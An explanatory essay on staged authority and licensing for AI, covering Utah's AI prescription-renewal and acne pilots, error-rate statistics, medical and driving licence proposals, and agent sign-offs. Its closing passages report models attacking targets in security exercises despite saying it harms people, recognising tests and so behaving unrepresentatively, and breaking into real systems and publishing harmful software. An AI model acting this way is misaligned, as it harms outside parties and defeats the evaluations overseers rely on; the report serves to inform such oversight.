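The system must pass a case to a doctor if the pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor. These two routes matter because automatic referral works only if the system recognises that a case is difficult. A check pilot beside a new first officer can step in without being asked.

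### 250 patients or 250 per class?

A Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to doctors.

Dinsmore describes a first phase in which a doctor verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is stricter than the signed agreement, which sets the number at 250 patients in total. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, gives the same total as the agreement in Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

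The FAA counts a pilot's supervised hours separately for each aircraft type, but Utah's agreement pools all 192 entries on its drug list. The list has nine classes, so requiring 250 reviewed renewals for each class would bring the total to 2,250. One class contains five drugs that prevent blood clots, and a mistake with some of them can cause serious bleeding. If patients asked for every drug on the list equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 requests would be for one of those five.

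### Failing, stopping and updating

The agreement lists measures for the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often the AI approves a request, but sets no level that the system must reach. A reader therefore can't tell whether 94 percent agreement would be a success or a failure. Doctronic must report the agreement rate separately for approvals and refusals, which is useful because a wrong approval can injure a patient, while a wrong refusal usually causes a delay.

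State officials have since added a general condition in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026): the system must show "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin. The decision therefore depends on their judgement as well as the number of patients.

Stopping the trial is easier, because either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. State law also allows a company to be removed immediately if it breaks the law or its agreement, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. Pharmacists and patients can refer a single renewal to a doctor but cannot stop the trial.

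The agreement has no rule on retesting the system after a software change. Yet in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. The company must check the integrity of its software, but these checks detect tampering or corruption, not whether a deliberate update has made the system worse. The office must approve any amendment to the proposal in writing, but the agreement does not specify whether a new model version counts as an amendment. Doctronic could therefore replace the model after the 250th patient and argue that the new one had already completed the first phase.

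### Who answers for a mistake

Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies. The Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for renewals within the trial. It gives similar protection to a doctor who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber, without dealing directly with the patient.

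The doctor named on a Doctronic prescription renewal may not have made any judgement about the patient, unlike the person named in an airline's training record, who judged the newcomer. The company's own liability therefore matters more, but Doctronic tried to limit it in its terms of service, which stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

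The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. The office applied the lesson from that trial in its agreement with Nolla. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and requires the company to submit those terms for review before launch.

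### The medical board asks for a suspension

The first phase required a doctor to approve every prescription, so Fortune (2026) was premature in reporting at the launch that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". Fortune also reported that physician groups had objected.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Without those checks, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

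Officials refused the next day. They said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the trial if it proved unsafe. They also invited the board to review the trial's data and future proposals. The board has only an advisory role, so it could not force them to comply.

The reply defended the first phase reasonably well but did less to address the board's worry about what happens when doctors stop checking first. The office took up that question in its May memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably show recent kidney tests, blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats.

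The office also argued that ordinary care often falls short of the board's standard. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. Requiring full health records would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

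The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but a pharmacist can look at the patient and often knows them. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing a prescription for lisinopril, which treats high blood pressure.

The office also relied on the drug list, which it described as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent blood tests for four drugs on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about the list. Experts had reviewed the list before launch, so the later changes support the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

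### Results so far

The fullest official account of results is an update, written about three months after launch, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated each reported disagreement between the AI and a doctor on a published scale of medical risk, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

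The trial was still in its first phase, so the lack of serious incidents reflects the AI and a doctor working together. The disagreements are better evidence about the AI alone, but the update does not give the number of disagreements or patients. The office also lacked robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure later. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

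Doctronic's case for the trial depends on those benefits. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. People also miss medicine because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewals would not solve.

Doctronic had also tested its AI before the trial. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of cases. The company chose renewals as a lower-risk place to start, but the study was not a test of renewals. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, which is different from renewing a heart drug for someone who feels well.

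### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI can choose only from a set of approved treatments applied to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

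For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before Nolla sends it. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Accounts differ on whether this stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500. Doctors then check a sample every week. The trial ends on 5 October 2027.

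Daily review gives a doctor some chance to correct a mistake before it does much harm, since the effects of using the wrong cream for a day or two are usually easy to reverse. Delayed review would not work for supervised flying, because a check pilot has to correct a bad landing as it happens. It could work for an AI agent's actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting a document, but not for sending money or deleting the only copy of a file.

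The state has changed its approach in other ways since Doctronic. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that members of the medical licensing board had helped develop the acne trial (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla's 12 months also began when patients could use the system, whereas Doctronic's began when the agreement took effect, some weeks before launch.

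Nolla must follow the safety plan in its proposal, and all the parties must sign any change to the plan. A software update would need their signatures only if it departed from the plan. Boyd and Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL about the stages and the monthly reports but didn't give an error rate that would stop the AI from advancing. State law on removing a company also applies to Nolla.

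Fadul also belongs to the team of doctors overseeing the trial, so Nolla has the same conflict of interest as an airline whose own check pilots assess its newcomers. The FAA has observers assess check pilots, and an outside doctor could similarly assess Nolla's reviewers by grading some of the cases they approved.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described a different problem to ASCO AI in Oncology. A state can waive only its own rules, and Nolla's system may count as a medical device under federal law. If so, it might have needed Food and Drug Administration review before the trial began.

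### What a run without errors can show

Suppose doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3 percent for 100 cases.

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The table also shows what each rate would mean in wider use.

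| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true error rate could be far lower than 3 percent, but the trial has not ruled out a rate that high. A system that makes three errors in every 100 cases would still complete 100 cases without an error about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error. An AI system can handle that many cases much sooner than any one doctor could, provided the company does not keep changing the system.

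A perfect run is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96 percent, doctors would disagree about four times in the first 100 cases and 20 times in 500. Some disagreements would be matters of taste and others might be dangerous, so someone has to decide which ones count as errors before seeing the results. One real error in 100 cases would raise the highest error rate compatible with the results from about 3 percent to 4.7 percent.

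The calculation also holds only if the doctor catches every error. If doctors caught only 80 percent of errors, 100 cases with no detected errors would be compatible with an error rate of about 3.7 percent. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may be inclined to accept it, and Doctronic's agreement does not require the doctor to decide independently.

### Rare harms and unusual patients

Suppose one Nolla patient in 1,000 has a skin disease that looks like acne in photographs, and the AI always treats it as acne. The AI's error rate is 100 percent for people with that disease but only 0.1 percent across all patients. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients has the disease, and a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 does, so the AI would probably have a clean record after 500 patients even though it cannot recognise the disease.

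Early patients may also differ from later ones. The Utah office acknowledged that it did not know how people who choose to use Doctronic differ from other patients. If the first few hundred are mostly young and healthy, their results are weak evidence of how the system would perform for a 78-year-old who takes nine medicines.

The trial can miss some of the AI's errors even when it includes a patient whose case triggers them. For example, a man might ask Doctronic to renew a blood thinner after his kidneys have got worse since his last appointment. The drug may now be unsafe for him, but he feels well and does not know the result of his latest blood test. If the AI finds nothing wrong and approves the renewal, a doctor looking at the same information might approve it too, so the trial would record an agreement. The instructors and examiners of the Three Mile Island operators had a similar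 shared blind spot.

If the man bleeds two months later, the doctor's review will already be over. Doctronic must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a hospital may not connect the bleeding with the renewal, or may not tell the company. Following up with every patient on a high-risk drug after 90 days would find more of these cases than reviewing the original decisions again.

The final phase makes rare errors even harder to find. If Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a random 5 percent sample would miss all 10 in about six out of ten months. Doctors could improve their chances by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and fewer renewals of vitamins. They would still need a small random sample of everything else, because they can only guess which drugs the AI will get wrong.

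## Proposals to license AI systems as people are licensed

Neither of the AI systems on trial in Utah holds its own licence. Several researchers want AI systems to be licensed much as governments license doctors, drivers and pilots, but others think this confuses a product with a person.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a thesis on naval aircraft, explains that aviation already uses different processes to approve aircraft and pilots. Naval officials clear an aircraft for flight by analysing its engineering risks, assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. Qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer decides to rely on that pilot's judgement when something goes wrong. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot, so officials must decide how to approve the software that does the pilot's work.

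### Driving tests for self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, wants to adapt tests that people already take. She has called for driverless cars to pass a vision test, according to Offline Report's *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018). California tested human drivers' eyesight but did not test the software that combines data from a driverless car's radar, ultrasound and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

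A vision test for human drivers can be short because the examiner can assume that someone who reads the letters on a chart can also recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. Duke Today (2018) reported Cummings's warning that stickers could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A vision test for cars would therefore have to cover recognition as well as sharpness. It would also have to repeat each task many times. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes driving cars with automated driver assistance towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times. One system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian, which a single run might not have revealed.

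In the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle proposed an entry examination covering vision, traffic rules and driving skill. They argued that cars from different manufacturers will perform differently on the road because their sensors, maps and software differ. On that reasoning, one test could cover every car with the same equipment and software, whereas each human driver needs a separate test.

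*Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports a mixed answer on graduated licensing, which restricts new drivers while they gain experience. One reason for doubt was that self-driving cars would not benefit from it as people do. But people can still learn how a car behaves by watching it during a restricted period, even if the car itself learns nothing.

### Licensing medical AI

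The most detailed proposals for government licences come from medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing general-purpose AI in much the way that states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They see limits in approving such AI as a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and one company may build it, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins.

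Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, apply the idea to AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has described how both schemes would work:

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests of specified competences | At least the median human score on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialist examinations |
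| Supervised stage | A pilot in an accredited health system, like a doctor's residency | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| Scope of the licence | Named functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting |
| Main authority | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new office in the federal health department |
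| Staying licensed | Annual retests on updated benchmarks and reports on clinical performance | Renewal every one or two years, with continuing monitoring |
| Losing the licence | Probation, suspension or revocation after complaints | Expiry unless renewed |

Passing the medical licensing examination is weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a medical student. A student normally reaches the last part of the examination only after years with patients and instructors. An AI could do well on the questions without ever taking a history from a frightened or confused patient. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the supervised stage, and its value would depend on how many patients it covered and how many errors it allowed, as in Utah's trials.

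The two proposals also differ in what they license. According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), Bressman's plan would give the developer a licence for the base model. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of the licensed tasks the model could do there, and could switch it off if it missed local quality thresholds. This resembles a pilot's type rating followed by training at a particular airline. Bergman's licence is closer to a reactor operator's, which is valid only at a named plant.

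Bergman wants AI tested where it will work mainly because clinical risk depends on how a hospital uses a model. Bergman told Penn LDI that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients, as the Epic Sepsis Model had shown. A licence for one setting deals with this problem but could mean repeating the supervised stage at hundreds of clinics, including the understaffed rural ones Bergman most wants to help.

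Liability is harder to settle. In Bressman's plan, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the AI has a restricted licence or does higher-risk work, and developers become liable as it gains autonomy, so responsibility roughly follows control. But a developer could limit its liability by keeping a clinician formally in charge who has no time to check the AI's work. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call responsibility for errors "a thorny question" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the proposal. They also expect some central regulation before deployment to remain necessary, and are unsure whether licensing boards could develop the expertise to judge AI.

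Bergman would keep states out of certifying clinical competence, but two policy groups have drafted state laws that would involve them. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider, distinct from a medical device. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would declare that state regulation must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. Such protection is a reasonable concern if doctors sit on the board that decides whether AI may compete with them. But if calling an AI a provider exempted it from the rules for devices, the licence would replace an engineering review instead of adding to it. A state could not waive the federal rules, though, as in Utah.

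### A flight school for AI pilots

ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots?* describes a research project that would add training and checks like those for human pilots to the usual software assurance. The project uses a commercial flight simulator. An electronic flight instructor demonstrates manoeuvres and emergency procedures, which the AI learns by imitation. An electronic flight examiner then assesses safety, stability, use of the controls, economy and whether the AI achieved the aims of the flight.

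The examiner compares the flight with target values, using both the average deviation and how much the deviation varies. Suppose two AI pilots must hold 3,000 feet. The first flies steadily at 3,020 feet, while the second swings between 2,800 and 3,200. The second is closer to the target on average, but its variation shows it is flying much worse.

Automated grading avoids the disagreements between instructors that arise in competency-based training for people, and it suits software that may need far more practice than a human student. But the examiner's assessments also feed into the AI's reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn higher scores. If the scoring overlooks a dangerous habit, the AI could learn that habit and still pass. A flight school could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios and scoring methods out of training, much as reactor instructors who have seen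 an examination may not teach the applicants taking it.

The Stuttgart project trains and examines AI pilots but does not license them, and it has no equivalent of flying passengers beside a check pilot. Its researchers leave open whether the method could lead to a licence. They also want to know whether people would trust an AI pilot more if it had met the standards set for humans. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists.

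People can trust a familiar test for the wrong reasons. In The Hill, researchers at Mcity, a transport partnership at the University of Michigan, propose safety tests for self-driving cars, partly because only 13 percent of drivers in a survey would trust one. They also cite a 92 percent reduction in bodily injury claims for the self-driving company Waymo compared with human drivers. If that comparison is fair, such a record is better evidence of safety than a passed driving test, even if a test reassures passengers more.

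### Earning autonomy one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, apply staged authority to AI agents that do professional work. No government is involved. The professional who directs the agent examines it and decides how much it may do, separately for each skill:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Study the professional's work | Guides what the agent infers |
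| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepare work for use | Approves it before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Complete the task | Deals with exceptions |

An agent starts in the observation tier and needs only the professional's permission to leave it. After that, the system counts how often the professional corrects the agent's work in successive batches. To be promoted, the agent must have a correction rate below its rate three batches earlier and no higher than a set limit. If the professional has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the agent's work must also pass it. A person must still authorise the promotion.

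Suppose an agent drafts letters to clients in batches of 50, and its manager sets the limit for corrected letters at 5 percent. The manager corrects 12 letters in the first batch, then 7, 4 and 2. The correction rate has fallen from 24 percent to 4 percent, so the manager may promote the agent. But 2 corrections in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An agent whose true rate stayed at 10 percent would need two corrections or fewer in about one batch in nine, so it would eventually meet the limit by luck.

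The formula promotes an agent only if its correction rate falls, so an agent that never needs a correction cannot be promoted. It would need an exception for agents that are good from the start.

An agent loses authority more easily than it gains it. The system automatically demotes a skill when the correction rate gets too high or the work becomes too unfamiliar, and the agent must meet the promotion conditions again to regain its authority. The recency rule for airline pilots is also automatic.

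The count of corrections is the weak point. Once an agent works autonomously, the professional looks only at exceptions, so corrections may become rare because nobody is reading the work. Even before then, a tired reviewer may approve everything. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean careless reviewing, and recommend "periodic seeded checks". A company could insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer catches. Utah could do the same to estimate how many mistakes its reviewing doctors miss.

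Weber and Taneja's small pilot study tested an AI's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. A second AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured guidance on a professional's methods. On prompts about a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the grade for offering a clear and realistic next step was just 0.770. A method that combined several drafts raised that grade to 0.905.

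Grading the six qualities separately revealed a weakness that the average mostly hid, as averages could in reactor operator examinations before Three Mile Island. But an AI judge assigned the grades, and they had no confidence intervals. The pilot study also did not promote or demote any agent, so it gives no evidence that the rules for gaining and losing autonomy work.

### Certifying the product instead

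The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) states that "Automation is a tool, not a person". The FAA discourages even words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because they can mislead pilots about what a system can do. Its European counterpart, EASA, uses "human-AI teaming" as a category in its guidance on machine learning, but it too treats AI as part of a product. EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent them, and verify the trained model against its requirements.

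The FAA's framework categorizes the automation of each task instead of the whole aircraft. The pilot must monitor "supervised" automation and be able to take over from it. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but the pilot does the task in conditions the automation cannot handle. "Autonomous" automation must respond appropriately in all possible conditions, because the pilot has no way to do the task. The required reliability depends on the category and on how much harm a failure could do.

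Engineers assess software that moves fuel between an aircraft's tanks by asking what would happen if it stopped, moved fuel at the wrong time or relied on a faulty gauge. Where the consequences would be serious, they add a second gauge, an alarm or a manual valve. An examiner might watch a thousand normal flights without seeing the gauge fail, and so never learn how the software responds when it does.

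This ability to look for failures that have not happened yet is the best argument for certifying AI as a product. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in Safe Autonomy's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) that a human driving test covers only part of what makes someone fit to drive. Even a skilled 12-year-old can't get a licence, because the minimum age of about 16 stands in for the maturity to notice that something is wrong, become more cautious and improvise. Nobody knows how to test a car for that. Koopman would require evidence of rigorous engineering as well as a road test, because no set of tests can cover every situation.

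*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also concludes that software standards suit AI better for now, partly because they allow testing in depth. Engineers can replay a failure thousands of times with small changes and inspect the software at each step, which they could not do with a pilot. The paper still considers operator-style licensing a promising direction for research.

Supporters of licensing can reply that this kind of analysis depends on knowing what to look for. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that certification often assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a fuel pump but poor for an agent that reads email from anyone and writes its own programs. Engineers also cannot work out everything a large model might do by reading its parameters. People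 are just as hard to analyse in this way, which is why examiners judge them by what they do.

Product certification has also relied on licensed people to cover its gaps. The FAA acknowledges that designers struggle to anticipate every condition, and that pilots deal with situations the designers did not foresee. If software takes over the pilot's task completely, it may be difficult or impossible for the pilot to deal with those situations. Certifiers then need evidence of how the software handles them, and watching it work is one of the few ways to get it. Koopman's objection still applies, since a supervised trial may contain no unforeseen situations, but engineering records cannot show good judgement either.

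### Evidence from both

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, combines the two approaches. A controlling authority would license a system for particular missions and environments. The evidence could include mathematical proofs about the design, test results, earlier certification of related abilities and the system's operating history. Systems that learn would need periodic recertification.

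For example, a reconnaissance drone might first get a licence to fly in light winds over flat ground. With more evidence, it could get separate licences for strong winds and for areas with trees or buildings, and only later a licence for both together. The combination should be tested separately because wind makes it harder for the drone to follow its path, and near a building a small error can cause a collision.

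A licence can also cover a person and a system together. IDA, the research institute where Tate and colleagues did this work, suggests certifying only certain human-system combinations in some cases. For example, a hospital might let an AI work only with clinicians who have passed seeded checks.

The combined approach takes a lot of work to maintain because a design change can invalidate the evidence behind a licence, and developers then have to qualify the system again. Tate and colleagues suggest building the argument for a licence from separate parts, so that a change to one part does not always require repeating all of the work.

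A company could divide the work this way for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Separate payment software, which the agent cannot change, would block any payment above $500 or to an unapproved account. This software would be small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. Recognising a duplicate or inflated invoice takes judgement, so the company could test the agent on sample invoices and then under supervision. The engineers might also notice that 1,000 wrong payments of $500 would cost $500,000 and add a daily limit, which a supervisor who saw the agent pay 100 invoices correctly would have no reason to consider.

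## Task sign-offs, examinations and supervised trials for AI agents

A company that wants an AI agent to work alone has to decide what the agent may do before deciding how to test it. A pilot's certificate covers a kind of work, the type rating covers a type of aircraft, and the seat determines how much the pilot may decide alone. An agent's sign-off could similarly specify a task, a set of tools and a permission level.

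| | Airline pilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Flying passengers on scheduled flights | Handling refund requests |
| Equipment | Boeing 737 | The shop's order records and payment service |
| Authority | First officer, under a captain | Proposes refunds for a person to approve |

A change in any row requires a new decision. An agent that can only read order records has a different job from one that can also alter them, even if both have the same instructions.

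Deciding where one task ends and the next begins is harder. The FAA can compare two aeroplanes and judge how far a pilot's skill will carry over, because pilots learn and forget in fairly similar ways. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI agents, and tasks that seem similar based on experience with people may be quite different for a model.

### Good charts and bad graphics

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and it made one attempt at each task without human help.

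The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when the researchers asked the same model to design a graphic, it crammed in too much information, even though they had given it many examples of Epoch's style. A manager who saw a human designer make good charts would expect at least passable graphics from the same person, but that expectation would have been wrong for Fable 5.1. A sign-off for basic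 charts was therefore reasonable, but one for "graphic design" would have been too broad.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a company choosing between them by the index would have missed this difference.

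Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. Many benchmarks also measure progress over earlier AI systems instead of comparing AI with people.

Even an agent that meets each requirement 82 percent of the time could fail most jobs. If a job had ten requirements and the agent's failures were independent, it would meet all ten only about 14 percent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which would raise that share, but someone would still have to check every piece of work to find the bad ones.

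The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by judging whole projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an AI's work on a real freelance project with a paid professional's, and count the project as completed only if the AI's work is at least as good. The newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors, so companies may soon have many more tasks worth signing off.

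### Why the sign-off should be narrow

Epoch's results come from a few tasks at one organisation, and allowing only one attempt was a hard condition, since a new employee would normally get comments on a draft and try again. The result also depends on whose standard applies, since two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the uneven results are good evidence that success at one task doesn't show a model can do another.

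Benchmarks also show some unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Those gaps are small, and a company could look them up. It would have more trouble with the gaps Ethan Mollick describes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Mollick considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, yet still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He finds these weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

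If a company cannot describe an agent's weaknesses, it cannot write a reliable list of forbidden tasks. It is safer to list what the agent may do and send everything else to a person.

Companies want general-purpose agents partly because they can take on new work without a new project each time, and narrow sign-offs reduce that advantage. A company with 300 tasks would not want 300 examinations. It could save most of that effort by letting the agent draft almost anything and requiring a sign-off only where the agent acts without approval. Narrow sign-offs can also miss problems that arise when one task depends on another. An agent might do well at summarising complaints and at issuing refunds when each is tested alone, but leave out of its summary a detail that the refund depends on. The company would have to test those two tasks together as well as separately.

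### What a pass predicts

Passing the reactor operators' written examination, like passing the medical licensing examination, is stronger evidence about a person than about a model. A trainee who can explain how to respond to a coolant leak has normally spent months learning about pumps, valves and pressure.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), a team led by the University of Oxford, tested what happens when members of the public use a model that does well on medical questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group,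 whatever source they would normally use. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the several the chatbot offered. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models simulating patients, the results did not predict how real people would fare.

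The participants were acting out scenarios, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the study can't show how large the gap is today. Still, it shows that a system can score very high when given complete information and bring no measurable benefit to the people using it. A fair examination for an agent that deals with the public has to include members of the public, or at least people told to be vague, impatient and mistaken.

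An oral examination, like the walk through the plant that reactor applicants make, has a similar weakness, because an applicant who gives the right answer may not act on it. An agent that can recite the refund policy may still break it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated security exercises, the model Claude Mythos 5 often attacked targets even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

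Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can also make its behaviour in an examination unrepresentative. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an examiner also needs to know how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

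Examinations are still worth giving. A failure is usually more informative than a pass, because an agent that mishandles a clear case in a test will probably mishandle some at work. The company should run each question many times, because an agent may answer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

### What the tests before release had missed

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic, their developer, published an assessment of four such incidents. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published harmful software where anyone could download it, and 15 outside systems ran it.

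Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that the models would behave so badly. Anthropic had never given them a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Contact with the real world exposed a fault that the examinations had missed, as supervised work is meant to do.

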